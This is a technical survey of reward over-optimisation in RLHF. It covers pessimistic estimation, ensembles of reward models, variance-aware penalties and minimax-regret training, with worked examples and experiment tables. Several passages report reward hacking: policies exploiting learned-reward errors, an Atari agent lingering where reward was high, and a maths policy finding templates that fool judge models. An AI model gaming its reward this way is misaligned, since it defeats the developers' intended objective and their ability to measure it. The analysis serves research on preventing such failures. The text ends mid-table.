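*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with one prompt and four responses. A response's reward is the sum of the weights of its features. The true weights are −1 for feature 1 and 0.1 for feature 2.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward | Learned reward if B beats C |
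|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | No | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The developer knows the features but not the weights. Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. Nobody compares D with anything, but comparing A with B reveals the weight of feature 2, which is enough to rank D against C.

The estimated weight of feature 1 depends on the single comparison of B with C. C is better by 1, so under the Bradley–Terry formula B wins with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If B wins, maximum likelihood gives feature 1 the largest weight the model allows, about 1.36 when n is large. The optimiser then picks A, with a regret of 1. If C wins, the estimated weight is negative and the optimiser picks D, the best response. Expected regret is therefore about 0.27 for large n, and it doesn't shrink as n grows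 because all the extra comparisons are between A and B. The theorem gives a looser bound of 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate's error goes to zero as n grows under a common measure of fit, which counts each feature according to how often the comparisons test it. At n = 500, an error of 2.36 in the weight of feature 1 adds only 0.11 to this measure.

Their remedy, pessimism, is to keep every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data, score each policy by its lowest average reward across those sets, and choose the policy with the highest score. If a share p of the n comparisons tests a feature, the uncertainty about its weight is proportional to 1/√(pn). For feature 2, p is close to 1, so the uncertainty shrinks towards zero as n grows. For feature 1, pn is always 1, so the data never rule out weights that make A and B much worse than C. A pessimistic learner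 therefore rejects A and B whatever the result of the single comparison, and chooses D once n is large enough.

With probability 1 − δ, the regret of the pessimistic rule is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example 100 times at each sample size, with n between 10 and 500. As n grew, regret shrank under the pessimistic rule but not under the plug-in rule.

### When pessimism does worse

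Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the lowest reward has to be measured from some baseline, which was C in the result above. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the features that appear most often in the data. Here that would mean B, which is in every comparison. Relative to B, A is slightly better, but C and D might be much worse. With many comparisons, the pessimistic choice would then always be A, with a regret of 1. This is consistent with their general bound, which has a coverage term that grows like √n for this baseline. But the choice then depends on a constant that the comparisons can't determine, as it did for maximin in the introductory table.

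Pessimism also does badly in some states. Suppose feature 1 has a true weight of +1 instead of −1, so A is the best response, with a reward of 1.1. The table gives expected regret when n is large.

| Rule | Feature 1 has weight −1 | Feature 1 has weight +1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Pessimism measured from C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pessimism measured from B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

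The model allows both states, and a single comparison can't reliably tell them apart. If we judge the rules across both states, as Manski recommends, the plug-in rule has a smaller maximum regret than pessimism, so we would choose it under minimax regret even though this example proves that it can fail. Allowing every weight in the model raises the plug-in rule's maximum regret only to about 0.28.

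*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) gives a more general result for choosing among options with a fixed number of observations each. It considers rules that score each option using only that option's data. Such a rule can have a maximum regret within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible, whether it lowers uncertain scores (pessimism), raises them or leaves them unchanged. Minimax regret is therefore too weak a criterion to justify pessimism in that setting.

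I think the better argument for pessimism is that it helps a developer avoid doing worse than the policy they already have. The bound that Zhu and colleagues prove also holds if we replace the best policy with any other policy that the data cover well, such as a reference policy that generated the comparisons. A developer who mainly wants to avoid falling below that reference policy may accept missing some better responses. That priority is closer to a concern about over-optimisation than to one about regret.

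Zhu and colleagues also assume that the optimiser puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses an objective with a KL penalty and proves bounds for the plug-in rule that match the bounds earlier work obtained using optimism or pessimism. Whatever the reward function, the penalty limits how much more likely a response can be under the best policy than under the reference policy. So comparisons drawn from the reference policy give some coverage of every policy the optimiser might choose. But the limit can be a factor of hundreds of millions, as in the earlier comparison with the chi-squared penalty, so the coverage may be very thin.

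### Rewards that are either 0 or 1

A plug-in rule can fail even if labels have no noise and the true reward function is in the model space. Hanneke and colleagues prove this for responses that are either acceptable or unacceptable. The developer has m training prompts, each with k responses from the reference policy, and knows which of these responses are acceptable. The developer then gets a new prompt with k new candidates and has to return an acceptable one.

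The reference policy gives an acceptable response with probability at least γ on every prompt. If the number of candidates, k, is at least log(1/ε)/γ, at least one is acceptable with probability at least 1 − ε. For example, 24 candidates are enough when γ is 0.2 and ε is 0.01. Choosing an acceptable candidate is harder. A class of reward functions is learnable if, for any required success rate, finite values of k and m are enough, whichever function in the class is true.

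Their Example 1 has infinitely many prompts and two responses to each, a standard response and a variant. The standard response is always acceptable, while the variant may be acceptable on any combination of prompts. Someone who knows this needs no training data, because they can return the standard response whenever it is a candidate. If it isn't, the variant is the only candidate, so it is acceptable if any candidate is.

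A plug-in developer would fit a reward function to the training labels. Those labels contain no information about the variant on new prompts, so a function that marks the variant acceptable on every new prompt fits them perfectly. Both responses then have the maximum reward, and the optimiser may return the variant, which is always wrong if the variant is never acceptable. This failure requires both an unlucky choice of reward function and an unlucky tie-break. A developer who chose, from the functions that fit the labels, the one that marks the fewest responses acceptable would avoid it.

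The failure in Example 2 is harder to avoid. Suppose there are 101 possible responses in a fixed order, and for each prompt only those up to an unknown cutoff are acceptable. The reference policy gives either the last acceptable response or the first unacceptable one, with equal probability. A policy that returns the earlier of the two always gives an acceptable response.

Now suppose the developer must first learn a function that labels each response 0 or 1. On a new prompt, this function ranks the candidates correctly only if it changes from 1 to 0 at the cutoff. If it changes from 0 to 1 there, the optimiser chooses the unacceptable response. Changes from 1 to 0 can outnumber changes from 0 to 1 by at most one. So if the cutoff is equally likely to be at any of the first 100 positions and the optimiser breaks ties at random, it chooses correctly at most 50.5% of the time. More training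 prompts don't help, because each new prompt has its own cutoff.

Hanneke and colleagues conclude that the "learn-and-optimize" principle fails for binary learned rewards. They leave open whether it would work with real-valued rewards, which could encode a ranking. A score that falls steadily along the order would solve Example 2 without any data. Reward models in RLHF produce real-valued scores, so Example 2 doesn't show that they fail.

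### A pessimist who rejects both candidates

Pessimism succeeds in Example 2. If at least one of the two candidates is acceptable, the earlier one is acceptable under every feasible reward function, while the later one is unacceptable under some. The earlier candidate therefore has the higher worst-case reward.

In Example 3, the standard response and the variant swap rewards on one unknown prompt. For a new prompt with both candidates, only the standard response is acceptable under some feasible reward functions, and only the variant is acceptable under others. Each candidate's lowest reward across these functions is 0, so a pessimistic developer rejects both. A developer who scored whole policies instead would find that choosing between the two at random guarantees an acceptable response half the time.

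The developer can do much better by returning the standard response unless the training labels show that it is unacceptable on this prompt. This simple rule fails only if the new prompt is the exceptional one and the training labels don't reveal the problem. With 100 training prompts, the probability of both is less than 0.4%, however common the exceptional prompt is.

Pessimism fails here because it selects the worst reward function after the prompt has arrived, so it can treat each new prompt as the exceptional one. Wald would fix the reward function first and then average the rule's performance over training samples and prompts. In any one state, an exceptional prompt would probably appear in the training data if it were common, and would seldom matter if it were rare.

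### Choosing without estimating the reward

Hanneke and colleagues define an alignment dimension that measures how many relevant choices a class of reward functions leaves open. A class leaves d choices open if there are d pairs of responses, each attached to a prompt, such that for every way of choosing one response from each pair, some function in the class accepts all the chosen responses and rejects all the others. The alignment dimension is the largest such d.

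It is 0 in Example 1, because no function accepts the variant while rejecting the standard response, and 0 in Example 2, because no function prefers a later response to an earlier one. It is 1 in Example 3, because the roles can be reversed on any one prompt but not on two. The number of labels that can vary independently is infinite in Example 1, but varying them does not affect the best choice.

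They prove that a class is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. The method that succeeds is a tournament:

1. Take a random pair of responses from each training prompt, and keep the pairs in which exactly one is acceptable.
2. Use these to learn a comparator that predicts which response in a pair is acceptable.
3. On a new prompt, compare every pair of candidates and return the one with the most wins.

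Suppose 5 of 27 candidate responses are acceptable, and the comparator is right about every pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable response. Each acceptable response then wins at least 22 comparisons, and each unacceptable one wins at most 21. These bounds hold whatever the comparator predicts when both responses are acceptable or both are unacceptable, so its predictions need not correspond to any reward function.

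The guarantee requires a very accurate comparator. With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the proof uses 27 candidates, which form 351 pairs, and allows the comparator to err on only about one random pair in 70,000. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how few training prompts would suffice. They also assume that developers have several labelled responses per prompt, whereas ordinary preference data usually have one comparison between two responses per prompt.

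The tournament learns which candidate to prefer without determining which responses are acceptable, which illustrates Manski's point that a statistical decision function "need not perform inference" about the true state. It still learns its comparator before seeing the candidates, so Example 2 is a problem for binary scores, not for everything a developer might learn in advance.

One reason to estimate the state anyway is to save computation. Manski (2019), in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, adds that decision makers often see only the estimates that researchers report, as does a developer who downloads somebody else's reward model. In Example 2, a binary reward function would be a poor report because it leaves out the order of the responses, and no optimiser could recover that order from the function alone. A Bradley–Terry reward model at least provides a ranking.

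### Raters who reward progress

In the remaining theorem, the developer has unlimited comparisons covering every option, but misunderstands what the raters' choices mean. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows what can happen when a developer treats a choice made for health as a sign of enjoyment.

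In the example, an agent moves between a start, a halfway point and a goal. At the start it can stay or try to move to the halfway point, and each attempt succeeds with probability ε. At the halfway point it can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the start. The true reward per step is 0 at the start, −1 at the halfway point and M at the goal. The best policy always moves, with an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy goes to the halfway point and stays there, with an average reward of −1.

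The raters compare steps by the positions they lead to, and favour positions with a high value. A position's value is the total reward expected to follow from it under the best policy, relative to the long-run average. The standard method assumes instead that the raters favour positions with a high immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons linking all the positions, the learned reward for each position equals its value plus a constant. The results below use M = 100 and ε = 0.01, with the constant chosen so that the start scores 0.

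| Position | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.0 |
| Halfway | −1 | 97.1 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 |

Halfway is one step from the goal, so it scores almost as much. An agent that stays at Halfway collects 97.1 on every step, while an agent that always moves spends most of its time at the start and averages 1.9. Optimising the learned reward therefore gives a true return of −1, although 0.97 was possible.

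This happens for every ε between 0 and 1 if M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), a threshold of about 1.01 when ε is 0.01 and 2.33 when ε is 0.5. The best achievable return is positive whenever this condition holds. A much smaller error can have the same effect. If the learned reward in our example were correct except for a score of 5 halfway, staying there would earn 5 per step, while always moving would earn about 1.03.

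To model gradual optimisation, suppose the agent takes the plug-in policy's preferred action with probability p and the other action otherwise. The preferred action is to move when at the start and to stay when at the halfway point.

| p | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 48.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.999 | 88.2 | −0.82 |
| 1 | 97.1 | −1.00 |

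This is over-optimisation in a single state, with no sampling error. Leaving the start more often helps at first, but staying halfway for longer eventually cancels the gain. The kind of pessimism Zhu and colleagues propose wouldn't prevent it, because unlimited comparisons would narrow the set of plausible rewards to the wrong one.

The learned scores are still useful, but it is a mistake to add them up as if they were rewards. An agent that always moved to the neighbouring position with the highest score would go from the start to halfway and then to the goal, which is the best policy. Zhu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which raters judge actions by the total reward they expect to follow. The researchers fit that total directly and find that picking the highest-scoring action works when coverage is good.

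The developer can't tell from these choices alone which interpretation is right, so this is another case of partial identification. Raters who considered only immediate rewards of 0, 97.1 and 99.0 would make the same choices with the same probabilities, and the agent should then stay halfway.

Other raters might plausibly judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. A reward function that matched their judgements exactly would preserve the best policy, as Bradley Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2024. In our example, staying halfway would then score −1.97 and moving to the goal would score 0.

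Marklund and colleagues find some support for their mechanism in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent must climb a ladder to reach a key. The trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder, where the learned reward was high, and never went for the key. The mechanism requires a state where the agent can linger, so it seems more relevant to agents and long conversations than to single answers. The theorem about partial errors assumes that the learned reward is an exact mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely for real learned rewards.

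### What would fix each failure

| Cause of failure | Does pessimism help? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage (Zhu and colleagues) | Yes, if the data cover the best response well relative to the baseline | Compare the neglected responses |
| A needless estimation step (Hanneke and colleagues) | Yes in Examples 1 and 2, but not in Example 3 | Learn which candidate to prefer |
| A model space that excludes the truth (Marklund and colleagues) | No | Model how raters judge, or ask them a different question |

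In the last row, the reward functions the developer could learn include the true one, but the developer's assumption about how raters choose is wrong, so the fit favours a different reward function.

These are existence proofs, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary training fails in these ways. Zhu and colleagues put all but one comparison on the same pair, whereas repeated sampling from a fixed reference policy would gradually add comparisons of every response the policy can give. Hanneke and colleagues assume the least favourable fit in Example 1. Marklund and colleagues leave real environments to future work.

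Regret in these examples also need not mean that optimisation did harm. In the problem with four responses, a reference policy that chose at random would have an average true reward of −0.45. Full optimisation lowers this to −0.9 when B happens to beat C and raises it to 0.1 otherwise. Across samples, the plug-in rule averages about −0.17, which is better than the reference policy despite an expected regret of 0.27.

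## Ensembles of reward models that share the same errors

A developer who doesn't trust a single reward model can fit several, known as an ensemble, and optimise a combination of their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three combinations, which are the mean score, the lowest score and a penalised mean. The penalised mean subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean, which lowers the combined score of a response when the models give it different scores.

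Here is an invented example with three reward models, three possible responses and λ = 0.5.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 13 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Suppose at first that only A and B are available. Model 1 overrates B so badly that B has the higher mean, so a developer who optimises the mean gets B, the worse response. A scores higher on both the minimum and the penalised mean. Coste and colleagues argue that the minimum prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the true reward. That condition holds here because two models score B correctly.

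All three models overrate C. It comes first under every rule, although it is the worst response. The penalty for disagreement doesn't help, because the models' scores differ no more for C than for A.

The minimum and the penalised mean also depend on the constant added to each model's scores, which comparisons can't determine, as maximin did in the introductory table. Subtracting 10 from all of Model 1's scores leaves its predictions about raters unchanged, but both rules then prefer B to A. The mean ranks the responses as before. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by adding a training term that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero.

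The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula:

combined score = −β × log(average of exp(−score/β))

In the formula, an opponent can put more weight on the lowest scores but incurs a penalty, scaled by β, for departing from equal weights. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. The penalised mean, with λ = 1/(2β), matches the formula exactly if the scores are normally distributed, but can otherwise be far off. For B at β = 1, the formula gives 4.4, while the penalised mean is −2, which is lower than any model's score.

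### Errors that differ between models

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models, all trained from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. The researchers ran the experiments with correct labels and again with a quarter of the labels flipped, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

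With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-12,500 sampling, the ensembles' gold reward was about 30% higher than a single model's when the labels were correct, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward has no natural zero. In the noisy case, each of the three rules won about 58% of comparisons against single models, a more modest gain. The gold reward eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used either of the other two rules.

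In PPO without a KL penalty, taking the minimum or the penalised mean of the ensemble's scores reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing it required a KL penalty of 0.2, which removed much of the improvement.

The variance among the five models suggests why. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% when it optimised a penalised mean with λ = 0.1. Optimising the mean apparently moved the policy towards responses like B.

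Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether the reward models in an ensemble need to differ in more than their fine-tuning seeds. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles accurately. The first two used human comparisons.

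The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data. The largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, predicted 71.4% of the Reddit comparisons correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they didn't. Models from different pretraining runs therefore make more varied errors, so averaging them should cancel more of them.

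The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen response above one from the reference policy, again for the largest ensemble members.

| Reward used | Reddit, best-of-64 | Assistant, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Minimum, different pretraining seeds | 88.3% | 79.2% |

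Varying the pretraining seed roughly doubled the ensemble's advantage on Reddit posts but added less on the assistant task. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards did worse here than taking the mean, although it did slightly better with the smallest models on Reddit posts.

### Errors that every model makes

Some changes in the policies' behaviour persisted even when the reward models in the ensemble had different pretraining seeds. On the assistant task, about 8% of responses in the preference data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Policies trained for accuracy wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves fewer details to get wrong. A list or a longer summary isn't necessarily worse, so these changes are stronger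 evidence that the reward models share tendencies than that the responses got worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline cases but can make the same extrapolation errors far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy into that region.

In Manski's terms, an ensemble is a small model space. Someone who optimises the minimum acts as if the true reward of each response had to be one of the members' scores. In the example, the lowest score any member gives C is 6, but its true reward is 2. The pessimistic rule of Zhu and colleagues covers every set of weights that fits the data reasonably well, while an ensemble contains only the few fits that training produced.

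Manski makes a similar point about research on robust decisions, in which researchers start from a model, enlarge it to include nearby alternatives, and then treat the enlarged model as correct. He observes that published articles often don't state whether the enlarged model covers every state their authors consider feasible. If it does, the method applies Wald's theory. Otherwise, good worst-case performance within the enlarged model doesn't guarantee good performance in the states left out.

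Hahami and colleagues' formula comes from this line of research. Their opponent can change the weights on the members' scores but can't introduce a score that no member gave, so no choice of β would bring C below 6. They recommend using the minimum score when a reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, but this protects only against errors that at least one member avoids.

Comparing the members with one another can't reveal a shared error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this by raising the assumed true reward of a response and lowering every model's error by the same amount, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Response C's scores of 9, 6 and 9 could come from a true reward of 8 with errors of 1, −2 and 1, or from a true reward of 2 with errors of 7, 4 and 7. The scores therefore only partially identify the true reward, and adding more models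 to the ensemble won't change that unless we know something about their errors.

In the Reddit experiments, when one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, the score it gave rose by 2.21, while the scores given by models with other pretraining seeds rose by 1.68. About a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the model that made the choice. The rest could be real improvement, error shared by the models, or a mixture, and we can't tell which from the ensemble's scores.

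Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding members. If errors have equal variance and any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging J models reduces the variance as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models, and adding more can never raise that figure above 2. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar ceiling on the accuracy of a combined score.

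In an audit by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned model, and noise in that model is indistinguishable from an error shared by all four. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve this problem, but these are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab tried two models from different families on open-ended prompts, the rankings had a correlation of −0.21.

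### Variance-aware policies

Another approach is to limit how far the policy can move towards responses with uncertain scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward estimates. If r̂ is the mean score and σ² the variance, the best policy has probabilities proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r̂(x, y)/(β × σ²(x, y)))

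where β now sets the overall strength of the penalty. At β = 1, a response with a mean score of 4 and a variance of 4 gets the same boost as one with a mean score of 1 and a variance of 1.

They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO, then scored them with a separate gold model.

| Method | Average gold reward | Share of policies below the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
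| Ordinary PPO | 0.31 | 29% |
| Variance-aware PPO | 0.34 | 5% |

The averages aren't statistically different, so the benefit is a lower risk of ending up worse than the reference policy. Some of this benefit may come from a stronger KL penalty, since the variance averaged above 4 on benchmark responses, whereas ordinary PPO used a fixed multiplier of 1. A comparison with ordinary PPO at the same average penalty would show how much of the benefit comes from the variance estimates.

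The method's theory assumes that errors are independent across responses and average to zero, which rules out a consistent bias toward, say, long answers. The estimates came from ten final layers on one frozen model, so they could easily share errors from the rest of the network. Banerjee and colleagues also report six comparisons in which a language model gave a range of scores for each text. They trained on random draws from the range and defined the true reward as its midpoint, so the design ruled out shared error.

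Ensembles also take a lot of compute, and some recent work estimates uncertainty with a single model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a model to predict a range for each reward, with a guarantee about how often the range contains that reward. Such guarantees ordinarily require new responses to resemble those used for calibration, and optimisation changes the responses. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty estimates without optimising a policy, so its results don't show how reliable the estimates remain as optimisation changes the policy.

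### Does an incomplete set still help?

An ensemble that omits many feasible reward functions can still lead to better decisions than a single model. Manski's standard allows for this, because under it a wrong model can be useful. Calculating an ensemble's maximum regret would require a full state space, which none of these studies specifies. But we can check whether ensembles reduce over-optimisation in the states that researchers have tried.

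The clearest numbers come from Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant task, using reward models with 220 million parameters. The table gives the score from the larger T5 model after reinforcement learning. A lower KL penalty coefficient τ means stronger optimisation.

| Reward used | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean, different fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
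| Mean, different pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The values in all three rows eventually fall, but the drop from the highest value to the last is 1.78 for a single model, 1.46 for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 0.53 for one with different pretraining seeds. On Reddit posts, different pretraining seeds reduced the drop by about two thirds. With the largest reward models on the assistant task, the score was still rising at τ = 0.01 for both kinds of ensemble but had begun to dip for a single model.

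So even an ensemble that leaves out most of the state space can remove much of the fall. These figures may be too favourable, because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and could share their errors. The researchers found more over-optimisation when they used PaLM 2, a language model that had not trained on those comparisons, as the judge.

The gains were smaller in the audit by Afrin and Shihab, which used maths problems with checkable answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one answer was correct for 36.7% of the problems. The mean of five reward models selected a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single model. The minimum and the penalised mean both reached 10.8%, but neither differed significantly from the mean. The five-model mean beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage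 points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8.

Averaging also has theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that improvements in the learned reward carry over to the gold reward when the two are close enough on the reference policy's responses. Averaging brings them closer to the extent that the ensemble members' errors cancel.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides a harder test because its ensemble combined models from four developers. Each model judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and a policy was trained to raise their average confidence. Accuracy improved at first but collapsed with prolonged training, while the reward kept rising. The policy had found templates that most of the judges accepted even when the solution was wrong.

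The same researchers had more success with a single judge and a little outside information. The policy judged its own solutions, but for a small share of the training problems it was also given the correct answer when judging. Accuracy stayed stable through prolonged training when that share was 10%, and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

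## Training a policy for the smallest worst-case regret

An ensemble contains whatever reward models training happened to produce. A developer could instead write down a set of plausible true rewards and train the policy whose maximum regret across that set is smallest. Wang and colleagues do this, and their method comes closest so far to applying minimax regret to a learned reward.

### Plausible rewards around the learned one

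They start from a distribution over reward functions, because users like different things. A policy's welfare is an average over users, so only the mean reward of each response matters. For one prompt with n possible responses, a list of mean true rewards s₁, …, sₙ counts as plausible if

|s₁ − r̂₁| + … + |sₙ − r̂ₙ| ≤ δ

where the budget δ limits the total error. The learned reward could be wrong by δ on a single response, or by δ/n on every response.

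Imagine an opponent who sees the policy π and then picks the plausible rewards that give it the most regret. The opponent can always do this by spending the whole budget on raising the reward of one response, i. Always giving that response would then earn r̂ᵢ + δ, while the policy's own average rises by only δ × πᵢ, because the policy gives that response with probability πᵢ. Maximum regret is therefore the largest value, over all responses i, of

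r̂ᵢ − (average r̂ under π) + δ × (1 − πᵢ)

The opponent picks a response with a high learned reward that the policy seldom gives.

Suppose responses A, B and C have learned rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.5. The table compares four policies. The maximin policy maximises worst-case reward over the same set, which machine-learning researchers call distributionally robust optimisation.

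| Policy | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average learned reward | Worst-case reward | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Minimax regret | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Maximin | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Uniform | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The plug-in policy always gives A, so the opponent raises B to 1.3, which produces a regret of 0.30. The minimax-regret policy has a regret of 0.21 whether the opponent raises A to 1.5 or B to 1.3. The maximin policy does better than the others if A is overrated, but if A is worth 1.5 its regret is 0.35, higher than the plug-in policy's worst case.

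Wang and colleagues find the minimax-regret policy by a method called water-filling. It sets a threshold t and gives each response that scores above t a probability of (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ. This brings r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ down to t for each of these responses, so the opponent gains equally from raising any one of them. At t = 0.65, A gets 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 and B gets 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, which uses up all the probability. C scores below the threshold and gets none. In some problems, hedging against every rival would add more regret than it removes, so the threshold is higher and the leftover probability goes to the response with the highest score.

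A larger budget lowers the threshold.

| Budget δ | Minimax-regret policy | Maximin policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.02 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| 5.0 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

The maximin policy splits its probability equally among the responses it uses, while the minimax-regret policy always favours the higher scores. (The paper says that every response gets some probability once δ exceeds the sum of the scores' distances from the lowest score. That isn't always enough. With one response scoring 1, nine scoring 0 and a budget of 2, the minimax-regret policy still gives only the top response.)

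With a budget of 0.2 or less, no plausible rewards make B better than A, so the plug-in policy has no regret. Other problems show a similar pattern. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) studies neighbourhoods of an estimated distribution. If the loss is smooth and the plug-in choice is unique, enlarging a small neighbourhood typically moves the maximin choice in proportion to the radius, but moves the minimax-regret choice much less. The paper also proves that, for strictly convex quadratic losses and the distance measures its theorem covers, the plug-in choice minimises maximum regret at every radius. Someone who follows Manski's advice to look beyond a single estimate, but considers only states near that estimate, can therefore still end up with the plug-in rule.

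### From three responses to a language model

A language model can give so many different responses that even small errors per response add up to a very large total budget. Suppose the scores of all possible responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the budget allows an average error of 0.1 per response. The exact solution then spreads its probability over the top-scoring 45% of responses. The training algorithm avoids this by using only responses that the current policy produces.

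The algorithm builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, here 16, and makes a response more likely if its learned reward is above the group's average. Wang and colleagues keep this procedure and add a bonus to the learned reward.

In the simpler "hard" version, the response with the highest r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ gets a bonus of δ. For the plug-in policy in the example, these values are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. B therefore gets the bonus, which raises its reward to 1.3, and training shifts probability from A to B. Once B's probability passes 0.3, A gets the bonus instead, so the policy should settle near the minimax-regret mixture.

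With a real language model, the response that should get the bonus may not be among the 16 samples. The "soft" version therefore divides the bonus among responses, in theory in proportion to exp((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/T). A lower temperature T follows the exact objective more closely but makes the estimate from 16 samples noisier. Because any complete response has a tiny probability, the algorithm also rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 within each group, and rescales the budget to match.

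The budget can also grow during training. For any positive λ,

average size of the error under π ≤ (KL(π ‖ π₀) + L)/λ

where L depends on λ and on the reward model's errors on the reference policy's responses, but not on π. The limit on the error thus rises with the KL divergence, so the algorithm adds α times the KL divergence to the budget. (If the errors have heavy tails, L is infinite and the inequality gives no limit.) Ordinary RLHF charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Here the policy can move freely, but the further it goes, the more it hedges.

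The bonus spreads probability across several high-scoring responses, which limits the damage when one of them is overrated. It doesn't identify which scores are too high, so spreading probability won't help if the reward model overrates all of those responses for the same reason, such as their length.

### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on prompts from a public set of conversations. For the learned reward, they fine-tuned a model with about 184 million parameters on 20,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. This reward model agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs. They ran each method for 300 updates without a KL penalty and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table gives the highest gain in gold reward over the initial policy, with the learned reward and the KL divergence at the same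 point.

| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | Gain in learned reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
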